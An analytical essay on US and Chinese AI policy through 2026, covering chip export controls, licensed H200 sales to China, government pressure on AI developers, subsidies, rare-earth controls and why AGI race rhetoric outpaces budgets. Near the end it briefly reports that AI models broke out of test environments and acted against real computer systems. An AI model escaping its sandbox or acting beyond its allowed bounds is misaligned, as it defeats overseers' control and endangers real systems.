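In its last week, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes it as a tiered licensing system for the whole world, not just China. Close allies could have bought chips freely, while most other countries, including friendly ones such as India and Poland, would have faced limits. The rule would also have controlled exports of some models' weights.

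Military security explains the rule's treatment of Poland less well than it explains the controls on China, because Poland is in NATO. The rule makes more sense if US officials expected a small number of very large computing sites to determine which country led the world, and wanted to keep them in the United States and a few trusted countries. The rule would also have made smuggling harder, since chips often reach China through third countries.

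The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, after protests from industry and allied governments. It formally repealed most of the rule in November 2026, including the category for model weights. A government racing to AGI might well drop the limits on friendly countries so that American companies could build more data centres abroad. It is harder to see why it would give up the control on weights, which Aschenbrenner wanted to protect much more tightly. The repeal may matter little, because nobody was enforcing the control and the government had found another way to restrict models earlier that year.

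### From a ban to a 25 per cent cut

The administration also reversed its April 2025 halt on the H20 three months later, according to Becher's *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*. In August 2025, Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the government 15 per cent of what they earned from selling such chips in China.

After meeting Xi Jinping later in 2025, President Trump said he would also allow sales of the H200, which has more than six times the H20's processing power by the export rules' measure. He wrote that "$25% will be paid to the United States of America", in a post quoted by ArcaMax. The US constitution forbids taxes on exports, so the government collects its share as an import tariff when the chips, which TSMC makes in Taiwan, pass through the United States on their way to China. The licensing policy that took effect in January 2026 also requires independent testing in the United States,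 according to Nextgov/FCW's *Lawmakers worry over new rule that will allow sales of Nvidia’s H200* (2026).

Outsiders could only guess how many licences the government had granted until November 2026, when Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, published the department's records. The committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) reports that companies had asked to sell 3.4 million AI chips to China and that the government had approved more than 879,000. Reuters' *US Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips Sales To China In Six Months* (2026) dates these approvals to between December 2025 and May 2026. They included 150,000 chips for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba, 43,000 for the search company Baidu and 4,000 for the carmaker BYD. All four companies are on the Pentagon's list of firms with alleged links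 to the Chinese military.

The H200 does arithmetic about as fast as the H100 but has more memory. If each of the 879,000 approved chips matched an H100, together they would have raised China's computing capacity in June 2026 by about 40 per cent. The 3.4 million chips that companies requested would have more than doubled it.

In July, Jeffrey Kessler, the US official in charge of export controls, told Congress that exports of Nvidia's H200 chips to China had been "minimal", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). He had nevertheless pressed his staff to approve sales faster, according to three people cited in The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*.

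Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of these chips to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October, according to Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Nvidia announced total revenue of $115.8 billion for that quarter, so these sales made up about 2 per cent of it. A 25 per cent share of the sales would give the government $600 million. That is too little to explain the policy, although officials may have expected much more when they agreed to it.

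### Where the controls stood in December 2026

In mid-November Nvidia said it had stopped shipping these chips to China and had no current plans to resume. Its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, did not explain why. The American licensing policy remained in place, so the government could still approve H200 sales case by case.

The US government had meanwhile tightened its rules on renting chips. A Chinese company that cannot import a processor can use one over the internet in another country, such as Malaysia. Under a rule that took effect on 19 November, a supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows that the centre provides "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China. The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", which multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it handles.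 An H100 scores about 15,800, so roughly 760 of them reach the limit. Data centres that already exceeded it have 90 days to get a licence. The rule also requires licences for most sales of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because buyers there might pass them on.

Training a frontier model takes many times 760 processors, so this limit is strict. It is also hard to reconcile with the approval of 150,000 chips for Tencent alone, because a government trying to deny China computing power would worry at least as much about chips that Chinese companies own.

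Politics explains some of the inconsistency. *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) calls the rule the first policy response to the scandal over which Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had just lost his job. Huang had spent months lobbying for the H200 sales. The Commerce Department's export control bureau also made a point of saying that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule (BIS, 2026).

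Congress wanted a firmer ban. In January Mast's committee voted 42 to 2 for limits on chip exports to China, despite White House opposition (Roll Call, 2026). By early December leaders of both chambers had agreed to put three export-control bills into the annual defence authorisation act (Faisal, 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, citing Bloomberg). One would bar sales to China of chips as good as Nvidia's Blackwell, the generation after the H200, for at least 18 months. The bill would not stop case-by-case sales of the H200, and Congress had not yet passed it.

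The ban could end after 18 months. Nvidia is already selling a newer generation, Vera Rubin, so Blackwell will be fairly old by then. Legislators would choose a period like this if they wanted to keep China a generation or two behind. They would be more likely to leave the end date open if they expected a permanent winner.

### Why sell chips to a rival?

Suppose the 879,000 chips cost $30,000 each. The sales would bring in $26 billion, of which the government would collect $6.6 billion. Suppose also that the sales would raise China's chance of reaching AGI first by one percentage point, and that getting there first wins a prize worth $31 trillion. If the prize is certain to exist, the expected loss to the United States is $310 billion. The $6.6 billion is a fair price only if the government thinks the chance that the prize exists is about 2 per cent or less. If all $26 billion counts as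 a gain for the United States, the limit rises to about 8.5 per cent.

The administration answers that the sales weaken China in the long run. David Sacks, who was President Trump's chief adviser on AI, argued that letting Chinese AI run on American chips was better than giving China a reason to make its own. On this view, winning the race means the world uses American technology.

The argument is that Chinese developers who can buy H200s will keep writing software for Nvidia's processors, so Huawei will lose customers, and with them the money and experience it needs to catch up. Meanwhile, Washington will still be able to threaten to cut off the supply. If all this happens, China will have more computing power now but a weaker chip industry in ten years.

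That might be a good bargain in a long contest for markets, but it is a bad one if AGI is a few years away and the first country to build it wins for good, because the chips would help China during the years that matter and the United States couldn't take them back. The second step is also doubtful for now. Huawei cannot make enough AI chips to meet demand, so an H200 probably adds to China's total rather than replacing a Huawei chip. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* concludes that the sales give China high-end chips it would not otherwise have and help it build better frontier models.

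Some of the officials behind the policy did not expect AGI soon. Transformer quotes Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, who called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction, harmful and now effectively proven wrong". The sales are consistent with that view and conflict only with the talk of an all-important race. Scissors and Wong (2026) complain of this conflict in *The Nvidia Fiasco Is an Opportunity for Congress*, writing that Washington cannot claim to want to win while "aggressively protecting loopholes for China to exploit".

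Sacks also thought that the president should decide. He endorsed a post arguing that Mast's bill would handicap Trump's ability to position the United States favourably against China. Chip sales are useful in negotiations over tariffs and many other issues, but a government would be unwise to negotiate over something it expected to confer a decisive advantage.

### Power over American developers

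The US government used its power over AI companies much more freely in 2026 than before. Early in the year, Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance. The defence secretary responded by labelling the company a supply-chain risk. According to Denford and colleagues, the label effectively ended Anthropic's work for the rest of the government too.

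Because of the label, Anthropic lost government business and the armed forces lost access to some of the best models. A government that expected Anthropic to build something decisive would be more likely to take control of the company than to stop buying from it. The dispute looks more like one about authority, because generals don't want a supplier to decide how they may use what they have bought. They would probably object to similar limits from a truck supplier.

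President Trump's June order on advanced AI called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to the most capable models up to 30 days before release, and it disclaimed any licensing requirement. Yet on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, and customers did not get them back until 1 July. OpenAI also limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. An October analysis in Lawfare called the result a licensing system in practice.

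These measures slowed American companies down, but a government that believed AI confers decisive advantage could still want early access to models and a delay before their release. A developer that has to wait 30 days to sell a model can still use it internally to build the next one. The delay also keeps the model away from foreign competitors, who could otherwise study its answers and train their own models on them. Such a government would have more trouble defending the 19-day withdrawal, which took models away from paying customers whose money helps to fund further research.

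Fear of misuse explains the June measures better. Testing a model before release lets officials find out whether it helps people break into computer networks, and whether American agencies should repair their own systems first. Early access also helps intelligence services that want to exploit the same weaknesses. Officials could want early access for either purpose without thinking that AGI would bring permanent dominance.

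Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed an accord with the president on 29 September. The White House said on 3 December that they had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the accord's purpose is hard to judge until they come out. Strict rules against stealing model weights would help the United States stay ahead, while rules on dangerous behaviour by the models would suggest that the government is more worried about the technology itself.

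The accord is voluntary, and auditors and safety teams cost the companies very little compared with their data centres. But Anthropic's signature is notable because, within a few months, the same government had treated the company as a risk to the military, withdrawn its models and made it a partner in safety. A desire for control explains this sequence better than a settled plan to reach AGI first does. Another possibility, based on the RAND model, is that some officials want to win but fear an accident more than they did a year ago.

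### Land, permits and tax

The government has also helped companies build faster. In July 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to speed up permits for large data centres and the power lines and plants that serve them. That month the Department of Energy chose four of its own sites for data centres that private companies would pay to build. One was Oak Ridge in Tennessee, where the government had paid for the Manhattan Project's uranium enrichment plants.

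Faster permits can be worth a lot. If a company has to wait a year to use $10 billion of processors that will be out of date in five years, it loses perhaps a fifth of their useful life. Speeding up permits costs the Treasury almost nothing, and the people who live nearby bear most of the risk from weaker environmental reviews. A government that wanted only jobs and investment would do much the same, and the same administration has tried to speed up permits for mines and pipelines.

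Tax write-offs are worth even more. A company that buys $10 billion of processors could ordinarily deduct $2 billion from its taxable profits in the first year and the rest over the next five. The 2025 reconciliation law lets it deduct the whole $10 billion at once. At the 21 per cent corporate tax rate, that saves it $2.1 billion in the first year instead of $420 million. The company then has nothing left to deduct, so the government gets most of its money back later. At a 5 per cent discount rate, the delay costs the Treasury about $170 million.

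Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta expect to invest about $730 billion in 2026. If 65 per cent of that is equipment, as at Google, and all of it qualifies, the companies could put off about $80 billion of tax. The delay would cost the Treasury roughly $8 billion, which is more than the $7 billion a year of visible federal spending on AI. The real figure is lower because some of the equipment is abroad or unrelated to AI, and a company can defer only tax it would otherwise owe.

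Even so, the write-off is poor evidence that the government believes AI confers decisive advantage, because a farmer who buys a tractor gets it too. Congress passed a similar measure in 2017, long before most of its members had heard of AGI. Most of the benefit now goes to AI companies because they are buying so much equipment.

The terms of the government's Intel stake are slightly better evidence of its purpose than the price is. The government has no seat on the board, but it can buy another 5 per cent of the company cheaply if Intel gives up majority ownership of its factories. Officials evidently want an American company to keep making advanced chips. That would protect the country if a war over Taiwan cut off TSMC, and it would help in a race to AGI, but the United States would want chips for fighter aircraft and cars even without a race.

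### What Beijing restricts

China's strongest leverage is its control of rare earths, a group of metals used in strong magnets and in some chipmaking equipment. China refines about nine-tenths of the world's supply. In April 2025, days after President Trump announced very high tariffs, Beijing began requiring export licences for seven of them.

China went much further in October, extending its controls to five more metals and to some foreign goods containing even tiny amounts of Chinese rare earths. American rules similarly cover chips that foreign factories make with American tools. China would review exports case by case when the materials were for advanced chips or for AI with possible military uses. Strict enforcement could have slowed the construction of American data centres.

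But after Trump and Xi met at the end of October, Beijing suspended that month's rules for a year. Washington in turn lowered some tariffs and suspended a rule that had extended its blacklist to many Chinese companies' subsidiaries. If Chinese leaders had thought that AGI would soon give someone permanent dominance, they probably would not have given up their best means of slowing the United States in exchange for a year of calmer trade. They may, however, have doubted that they could use it without hurting their own exporters.

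Beijing's limits on buying American chips are even harder to explain as part of a race. Chinese officials began to let H200s in under case-by-case licences in August 2026. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, reported that ByteDance and Tencent received the first deliveries, but that each company had to keep most of its American allowance, thought to be up to 100,000 chips, outside the mainland. Reuters reported that by November several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each, while around 600,000 H200s sat in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports.

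Those 600,000 chips would have added more than a quarter to China's AI computing capacity in June. Companies short of computing power would have bought them at no cost to the state. The policy therefore directly reduces China's own chances of building AGI soon. The obvious motive is to guarantee Huawei and other local chipmakers a market. Beijing may also distrust the hardware. In 2025, Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia to answer questions about possible back doors in the H20.

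The restriction does a little less harm than it appears to, because Chinese companies can use the chips they keep abroad to train models and serve foreign customers. The American rule on remote access could end that arrangement. If it does, and Beijing responds by approving large imports in 2027, then Beijing probably cares more about computing power now than its 2026 policy suggested.

Beijing also guards people and companies. The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025 that the authorities had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid visiting the United States, partly for fear that they would reveal secrets. In January 2026 China's commerce ministry began reviewing Meta's purchase of Manus, an AI agent company that had moved from China to Singapore. The state gives up little by imposing such restrictions, though founders may become more reluctant to start companies in China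 if they cannot sell them. The restrictions show that Beijing considers its AI talent valuable. The United States has blocked foreign takeovers of chip companies for years on similar grounds.

### How much do ordinary motives explain?

Most of these measures would make sense even to a government that did not believe AI confers a decisive advantage. Mast has called chip controls a matter of "winning the AI Arms Race", but the examples he gave in a statement from the House Foreign Affairs Committee were mainly military, such as the use of advanced chips on the battlefields of Iran, Russia and Ukraine, and AI's influence on decisions about nuclear weapons. He also mentioned "whose AI can improve faster", which is closer to Aschenbrenner's argument. In January he had warned that China would probably overtake the United States if Nvidia could sell its chips there freely, but such a lead need not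 be permanent.

Trade explains much of the rest. Beijing tightened its rare-earth controls in response to American tariffs and restrictions, and relaxed them as part of a deal. When legislators moved to put the three chip measures into the defence bill in July 2026, China's government denounced them as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*), which is what governments usually say about trade barriers.

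The Cipher Brief's *America’s AI Strategy Is Fighting the Last War* disagrees that American policy is so ordinary. It argues that Washington treats AGI like the atomic bomb, as something a country either has or lacks, and that the chip controls follow from this mistake. It also argues that the controls are failing, because the American lead in frontier models has shrunk from more than a year to two or three months. This and the USCC's finding that the controls have left China far behind in computing power can both be true, since Chinese developers have become very good at doing more with fewer chips.

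Its description fits the Biden administration in its last two years much better than it fits the government that approved the H200 sales. Ordinary security and trade motives do not easily explain why officials wanted to ration chips for Poland or control the export of model weights, and belief in something like a decisive prize is a more natural explanation. The Biden administration left office a week after issuing the rule, and its successor abandoned the rule in less than four months.

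## What explains the gap between budgets and rhetoric?

In the United States, most officials who control budgets seem to expect AI to bring large advantages, but not a permanent one for the first country to reach AGI. Those who do expect a permanent advantage can see that companies are already spending hundreds of billions of dollars. China's government spends a larger share of its economy on AI than the American government does, but talks much less about winning a race to AGI. A shortage of chips and a preference for putting AI to wide use explain most of its choices.

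Several of the eight main explanations for the gap predict similar budgets, so the best way to tell them apart is to look at a government's other actions, such as whether it sells chips to its rival or guards its laboratories.

### Leaders may not believe in the prize

A leader who doubts that the first state to reach AGI will dominate permanently would treat AI as one important technology among several and budget accordingly. Sriram Krishnan, the White House adviser who called imminent AGI a distraction, is the clearest example in the current administration. Other officials may never have considered the question seriously. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) expects policymakers to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction while they have no experience of it.

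But many people in American national security do expect AGI soon. Between April and July 2026 the Institute for Security and Technology surveyed 111 practitioners, 87 per cent of whom had worked for the US government. *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) reports that 63 per cent expected systems like AGI by 2032 and 80 per cent by 2035. More than 93 per cent of respondents had worked on AI policy, risk or strategy, so they are not typical officials. The survey also had support from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI.

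People can expect AGI without expecting it to confer a decisive advantage. In the survey, 72 per cent of respondents put misuse by adversaries among their top three threats from advanced AI. Of those who gave both an estimate of the risk of catastrophe and the level they would accept, 61 per cent put the risk at or above that level. Respondents would not prioritise highly autonomous, general-purpose systems. Someone with these views could expect AGI within six years and still oppose a crash programme to build it.

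Some legislators also emphasize the risks of AI. The Federation of American Scientists (2026) described a meeting of experts and two members of Congress, where participants broadly agreed that the risks were serious but did not depend on a single milestone. *Will elected officials recognize this as a real threat?* (If Anyone Builds It) quotes one official who called superintelligence "one of the largest existential threats that we face right now". Such a threat is a stronger reason for safeguards, and perhaps a treaty, than for building superintelligence first.

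The senior Biden officials who tightened the chip controls are the best evidence that disbelief cannot be the whole explanation. They apparently believed AI could confer a decisive advantage, and Ben Buchanan, who advised President Biden on AI, said in an interview soon after leaving office that AGI would quite likely arrive during Donald Trump's presidency. Yet in fiscal 2024, while these officials were in power, the government spent only about $3.9 billion on AI research.

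### Companies may already be paying enough

A government can believe that AI confers decisive advantage and still add no money of its own if its companies are already spending more than the competition requires. This explanation fits the Biden officials well and matches the National Science and Technology Council's description of federal research as a complement to industry's work.

A government relying on companies in this way should still pay for whatever they neglect, most obviously security. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) claims that the Chinese Communist Party has almost certainly penetrated every leading American laboratory. Outsiders can't check this claim, but a government that expected these laboratories to produce a permanent advantage would be unlikely to wait for proof before securing them. Rendall and colleagues see no secrecy yet like that of the nuclear arms race.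 IANS's *US AI primacy strategy faces oversight gap* (2026) describes Washington as increasingly dependent on private firms to assess and control powerful AI.

Such a government should also step in if private money ran out. That has not happened, but OpenAI's chief financial officer prompted a small test in November 2025 by suggesting that the government might guarantee some of the company's borrowing. David Sacks, then the president's chief adviser on AI, answered that there would be "no federal bailout for AI", because other companies would take the place of one that failed. His answer makes sense if only OpenAI is in trouble, but it doesn't show what he would do if investors abandoned the whole industry.

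RAND's *Infinite Potential* exercise hints at what officials might do. Participants imagined a Chinese crash programme to build AGI and an American company asking for government support. They often favoured investing capital, relaxing energy regulations and giving AI laboratories access to sensitive or classified data, but they also had to decide whether to believe the company's claims about what its AI could do. Doubts about such claims might make a government hesitate even if it accepted the general case for racing.

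The proposed science cuts are strong evidence against this explanation. The explanation also cannot account for the European Union's small budget, since European companies invest far less in AI than American ones.

### The advantage may come from using AI

*Sprinters, Marathoners & Skeptics on the Future of AI & Power* (Webster, 2025) divides people who work on AI and national security into three camps. The sprinters expect AGI soon and think the first country to get it will probably keep its advantage permanently. Webster puts Buchanan and the heads of several AI companies in this camp. The marathoners expect AI to change one industry after another and think the country that uses it best will gain the most. The sceptics think AGI is decades away, if it comes at all.

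The three camps would write very different budgets. Sprinters would put AI ahead of every other long-term investment in national security, perhaps scrapping a new fighter or attack submarine. They would hoard advanced chips and build enormous data centres for training. Marathoners would build smaller data centres closer to users, improve the electricity grid and recruit skilled people from abroad. Sceptics would buy ships and missiles, and pay for AI only where it was clearly useful. The Senate committee's draft for 2027, which put missiles ahead of AI infrastructure, is closest to a sceptic's budget.

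Webster thinks the marathoners are the largest group among experts in both countries. He recommends their approach because a government can speed up later if AGI looks close. That is sensible if the warning comes early enough, but in Sytsma's simulations of an intelligence explosion, followers that waited for proof usually reacted too late.

The marathoners also define winning differently. AI Frontiers' *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?* contrasts a military victory with an economic one. A country preparing for a war fought with AI would guard its best systems even from friendly states, while one seeking economic supremacy would act more as if it were securing oil than building nuclear weapons. Sacks's hope that the world will run on American technology fits the economic view, in which selling chips abroad looks like progress.

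But the American government does not spend as if widespread use of AI were decisive either. The administration wanted to close the network that advises small manufacturers, which could have helped them adopt AI. The Cipher Brief says the US military can take more than a year to certify an AI model and its supplier. The marathoners' view explains much of what officials say about exports, but not why they spend so little on adoption at home.

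### Copying the leader

A state may expect to get AGI cheaply by waiting for someone else to build it. It could then steal the weights, hire people who know how the system works, or train its own model on the leading model's answers. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues cite a Stanford estimate that the performance gap between the best American and Chinese models had fallen from 17 points in 2023 to about 3. Copying is only one possible reason the gap narrowed, but a finance minister could reasonably question paying to be first.

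CNAS's advice to prepare for stealing China's AGI rests on this idea, and Rendall and colleagues cite researchers who think espionage could make any advantage short-lived. A state that agreed would spend little on training its own frontier models and more on spies and on computers that could run a stolen model. A leading state that feared this strategy would guard its laboratories closely.

A stolen model is much less useful without chips. If a rival copies an AGI's weights the day training ends, but the maker has ten times as many processors, the maker can still run ten times as many automated researchers, and its lead may start to grow again at once. China has spent more on its own chip industry since 2014 than a state would need to if it thought copying were enough. Copying also fails if the leader uses its first few months to prevent it. Anyone who expects copying to work must therefore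 doubt that the advantage would be permanent, or at least that the leader could secure it quickly.

### Race talk as a tool

People may talk about an AI race because it helps them get something else. Transformer traces the American talk of a race to 2017, when China's government said it wanted to be a world leader in AI by 2030. That year Sam Altman told US intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars from the government to keep up. One official who looked into the claim concluded that Altman was using it as a sales pitch.

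Companies soon used the story to argue against regulation too. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg warned the Senate that restrictions on technologies such as facial recognition could leave American firms behind Chinese ones. In 2024 opponents of a California bill on testing powerful models warned, on a website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". When the White House asked for comments on its AI plan in 2025, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its response and cited competition with China to argue for faster data-centre construction and looser copyright rules.

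Talk of an AI race also builds coalitions. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) reports that at a Senate hearing in May 2025, the Republican Ted Cruz said America had to beat China in the AI race and the Democrat Maria Cantwell said "we want to win against China". They could agree on that goal without agreeing on a budget. Samm Sacks, a researcher at the think tank New America, told Transformer it was an open secret in Washington that attaching the word "China" to a proposal gets it done.

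Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI governance, has criticised this language for years. In 2018 he and the philosopher Stephen Cave distinguished the dangers of talking about an AI race from those of an actual race, and argued that the talk alone could encourage people to neglect safety. He has since written, in a passage that Rendall and colleagues quote, that "US-associated actors" almost entirely constructed the story that China is racing to superintelligence for lasting dominance. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes a similar argument that the real race to AGI is mostly between American companies.

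If race talk is mainly a tool, the people using it should ask for things that cost the treasury little and serve their own interests. Many of their requests fit that pattern. Truthdig's *Why Trump Opted for Existential AI Risks* (2026) also describes race talk as a tool for the administration, which can call any slowdown a danger to national security. But lobbying has also raised spending. The Pentagon's AI budget request grew from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024 while the software companies Palantir and Scale AI lobbied for more. AI Now Institute's *AI Arms Race 2.0* argues that race talk now brings companies state patronage as well as lighter regulation.

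Self-interest doesn't show that the speakers are insincere. Transformer accepts that some are true believers. It also discloses that its main funder, formerly called Open Philanthropy, supported two of the research organisations that shaped the Biden administration's thinking. ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition* compares Anthropic's views on China to religious dogma, which criticises the company for believing too strongly. Anthropic wanted tighter chip controls while Nvidia wanted looser ones, and both said their policy would help America win.

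Lobbying may also convince officials that the rhetoric is true. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* reports that practitioners complained of senior officials who lacked technical expertise and relied on companies' claims. An official who hears the same warning from every supplier may come to believe it, even if the first supplier gave it only to win a contract.

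This explanation accounts for grand language much better than for small budgets. A president who uses race talk to defeat a regulation still has to decide whether to spend money on the race. The explanation is therefore strongest when combined with another, either that leaders don't believe AI confers decisive advantage or that companies are already funding the race.

### Slow budgets

Democracies often take years to fund a response to a new fear. The US executive begins preparing a budget more than a year before the money becomes available, Congress passes it late, and agencies then need time to sign contracts. High debt makes every new programme harder to pass. Officials who became convinced in 2026 that AGI was close would probably not have a large programme in the budget before 2028.

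In a survey of practitioners by Tkeshelashvili and colleagues, 59 per cent named speed of response as a main weakness in defending against AI threats, and one wrote, "We are fighting the war of 2023 still." Respondents considered skills, data systems and slow purchasing greater obstacles to military AI than the technology itself.

However, governments can move much faster when they are frightened. In March 2020, Congress passed a $2.2 trillion package within two weeks of President Trump declaring a pandemic emergency. China's government is faster still. In October 2023, partway through the budget year, it approved an extra 1 trillion yuan of bonds, mainly to rebuild after floods and prevent new ones. The bonds were worth almost 17 times as much as the national AI fund.

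Congressional delay also cannot explain why the White House requested less funding for AI research in fiscal 2026, or why it waited until the 2027 budget to request money for Sovereign AI Infrastructure.

### Shortages of chips, power and people

More money achieves little when supply can't grow quickly. If a government offered twice as much for advanced processors next month, it might mainly raise their price, because factories take years to build. Building power lines and training skilled researchers also takes years.

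This explanation is strongest for China. Kyle Chan, a researcher at Brookings, told Congress in April 2026 that Chinese developers focused on efficient models and practical uses in part because they had limited access to computing power and capital, and in part because of Beijing's own priorities. These reasons are hard to separate, because a government that cannot get enough chips for a race has good reason to say it prefers adoption.

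A government that believed AI would confer decisive advantage but faced shortages would spend heavily on removing them and take every chip it could get in the meantime. China has spent heavily on removing its shortages, but it has kept out most of the American chips on offer. Berg and Ho thought a US government project could still speed up computing growth, so shortages don't explain why the US government never asked for one.

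### Money out of sight

The missing money might be in secret programmes or in accounts not labelled as AI. The Manhattan Project shows that a democracy can hide a very large effort. Webster cites Julian Gewirtz, an expert on China, who has suggested that Beijing may be covertly committed to reaching AGI first. Outsiders cannot rule out a secret programme just because they haven't seen one.

A programme as large as the Manhattan Project would be very hard to hide today. It would cost the United States about $122 billion a year, more than the entire American intelligence budget of about $106 billion in fiscal 2024. It would also need gigawatts of electricity and millions of processors from a handful of suppliers, and Nvidia's investors would notice the sales even if they didn't know the customer. A secret programme costing $5 billion or $10 billion a year is much more plausible. It could matter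 a great deal if it protected or studied models that companies had already paid to train, but it would not close the gap between budgets and rhetoric.

Budget labels are a bigger problem in China. *American Affairs* describes a Chinese school of thought that expects AGI to come from machines that learn in the physical world, such as robots and self-driving cars, and not just from ever larger language models. If that is right, money for factory robots is partly money for AGI. CSET's *Wuhan's AI Development* similarly argues that researchers in the city are exposing AI to real industrial and social problems as a step towards general intelligence. A Western analyst would probably count the same projects as AI adoption.

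### How to tell the explanations apart

The table shows what each explanation predicts a government will do. The entries are rough because governments also have other reasons for most of these choices.

| Explanation | After a sudden jump in AI ability | When a rival wants chips | Spending by a country that is behind | Security at laboratories | If private funding falls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
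| No belief in the prize | Little change | Sells them if the terms are good | Modest | Left to companies | Lets companies fail |
| Companies already pay | More help for companies | Refuses | Large if its own companies are poor | Strict, at public expense | Replaces the money |
| Wide use matters most | More money for adoption | Sells if it gains customers | Large, mostly for adoption | Moderate | Protects useful services |
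| Copying is cheap | More spying and imitation | Worries more about model weights | Small on frontier models | Very strict in the leading country | Waits |
| Race talk is a tool | Louder talk | Depends on who is lobbying | Depends on local lobbies | Companies resist costly rules | Companies ask for rescue |
| Budgets are slow | Large requests, late money | Refuses, since this needs no budget | Late | Quick orders, slow funding | Late rescue |
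| Shortages limit spending | Money for factories and power | Refuses | Large, and buys every chip it can | Strict | Buys the spare chips |
| Money is out of sight | Secret programmes grow | Refuses | Large but secret | Very strict | Secret money fills the gap |
| What has happened | Inquiries, promises and lighter rules | Washington approved many sales | Large in China, small in the EU | Mostly left to companies | No general fall yet |

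Chip sales are the most useful sign of whether a government believes AI confers decisive advantage. A government that believed this would have a strong reason to refuse them. That would be true whether its budget was small because companies were paying, Congress was slow, supplies were short or the spending was secret. The Biden administration tried to stop such sales, so one or more of these explanations could well apply to it. The Trump administration approved many of them, which suggests that it either doesn't believe the claim or thinks wide use matters most. Rendall and colleagues also take the looser controls as a sign that the US government has not consistently been racing.

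Governments have had a few chances to respond to jumps in AI ability. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, Sacks said it showed President Trump had been right to cancel his predecessor's order on AI. His remedy was less regulation, not more public money. In July and August 2026, several companies and a British government institute disclosed that AI models had broken out of their test environments and acted against real computer systems. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues describe the response in Washington and the states, where legislators asked OpenAI for a briefing and attorneys general told it to keep its records. These are reasonable responses to a safety problem, but they do not amount to starting a crash programme.

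### Which explanations fit together?

Some of the explanations cannot both apply to the same person. An official who doesn't believe that AI confers decisive advantage cannot also be relying on companies to win that advantage, or running a secret crash programme to win it. Someone who blames Congress for a small budget must also think the executive wanted a larger one.

Other explanations are easy to combine. A politician who doubts that AGI will be decisive loses little by promising to win the race to build it. Slow budgets and shortages can limit spending whatever leaders believe. Private investment can make both constraints matter less, since companies can build without waiting for Congress.

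People who think wide use of AI matters most usually doubt that AI confers a decisive advantage, but someone who accepted Sytsma's model could hold the first view and still expect such an advantage. According to *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2025), most American politicians want to keep a general technological lead over China, a milder goal than racing to superintelligence.

### Whose belief does a budget show?

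The officials and organisations that make up a state don't necessarily share a single belief, as the political scientist Graham Allison argued in *Essence of Decision* (1971). The book, a study of the Cuban missile crisis, shows how a government's actions can come from organisations following their routines and officials bargaining with each other, with a result that nobody may have exactly wanted.

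Suppose, as in the earlier example, that a $100 billion programme is worth the money to anyone who puts the chance of a decisive prize above 6.5 per cent. An advisory commission puts the chance at 50 per cent and recommends the programme. The president puts it at 10 per cent and requests the money. The appropriations committee puts it at 1 per cent and refuses. The budget is zero, although two of the three thought the chance was high enough to justify the spending. The zero budget shows only that someone with the power to block the programme was not convinced.

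A budget can also look like evidence of a belief that nobody who approved it holds. For example, a committee that thinks AGI is nonsense might approve a data centre because its chairman wants the jobs in his state.

### The American government's many beliefs

The USCC was free to recommend a Manhattan Project because it didn't have to fund it, whereas appropriators have to take the money from something else. Rendall and colleagues quote President Trump as proclaiming "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", but he has also used chip sales as leverage in trade talks.

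His officials also disagree with each other. Krishnan's doubts about AGI are hard to reconcile with Jacob Helberg's warning that China was racing towards it. In January 2026 the Pentagon wrote in its AI strategy that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". It was mainly worried about fielding AI too slowly, which could happen even if the United States reached AGI first. In early 2025 the administration's cost-cutting team tried to dismiss recently hired federal employees, a group that, according to Rendall and colleagues, included most of the government's AI staff. The team probably chose them because they were easy to fire, not because of any view about AI.

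The chip sales divided Washington too. Phenomenal World's *Great Power Antinomies* (2025) says national security experts were angry that the administration had let Nvidia sell to China again. *US officials fear ‘supervillain’ China pulling ahead in AI race* (Quaggin, 2026) reports that Brian Mast, who later published the export licence records, and Senator Jim Banks warned about China eroding the American lead. They pressed for controls rather than a government AGI project.

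The Biden officials who worried most about AGI worked in the White House. The administration could write export rules without a new vote in Congress, but it needed one to create a $100 billion programme. This helps to explain why belief in AI's decisive advantage has been easier to see in American export controls than in American budgets. The small budgets of those years are therefore weak evidence of what these officials wanted, although they could have asked Congress for much more than they did.

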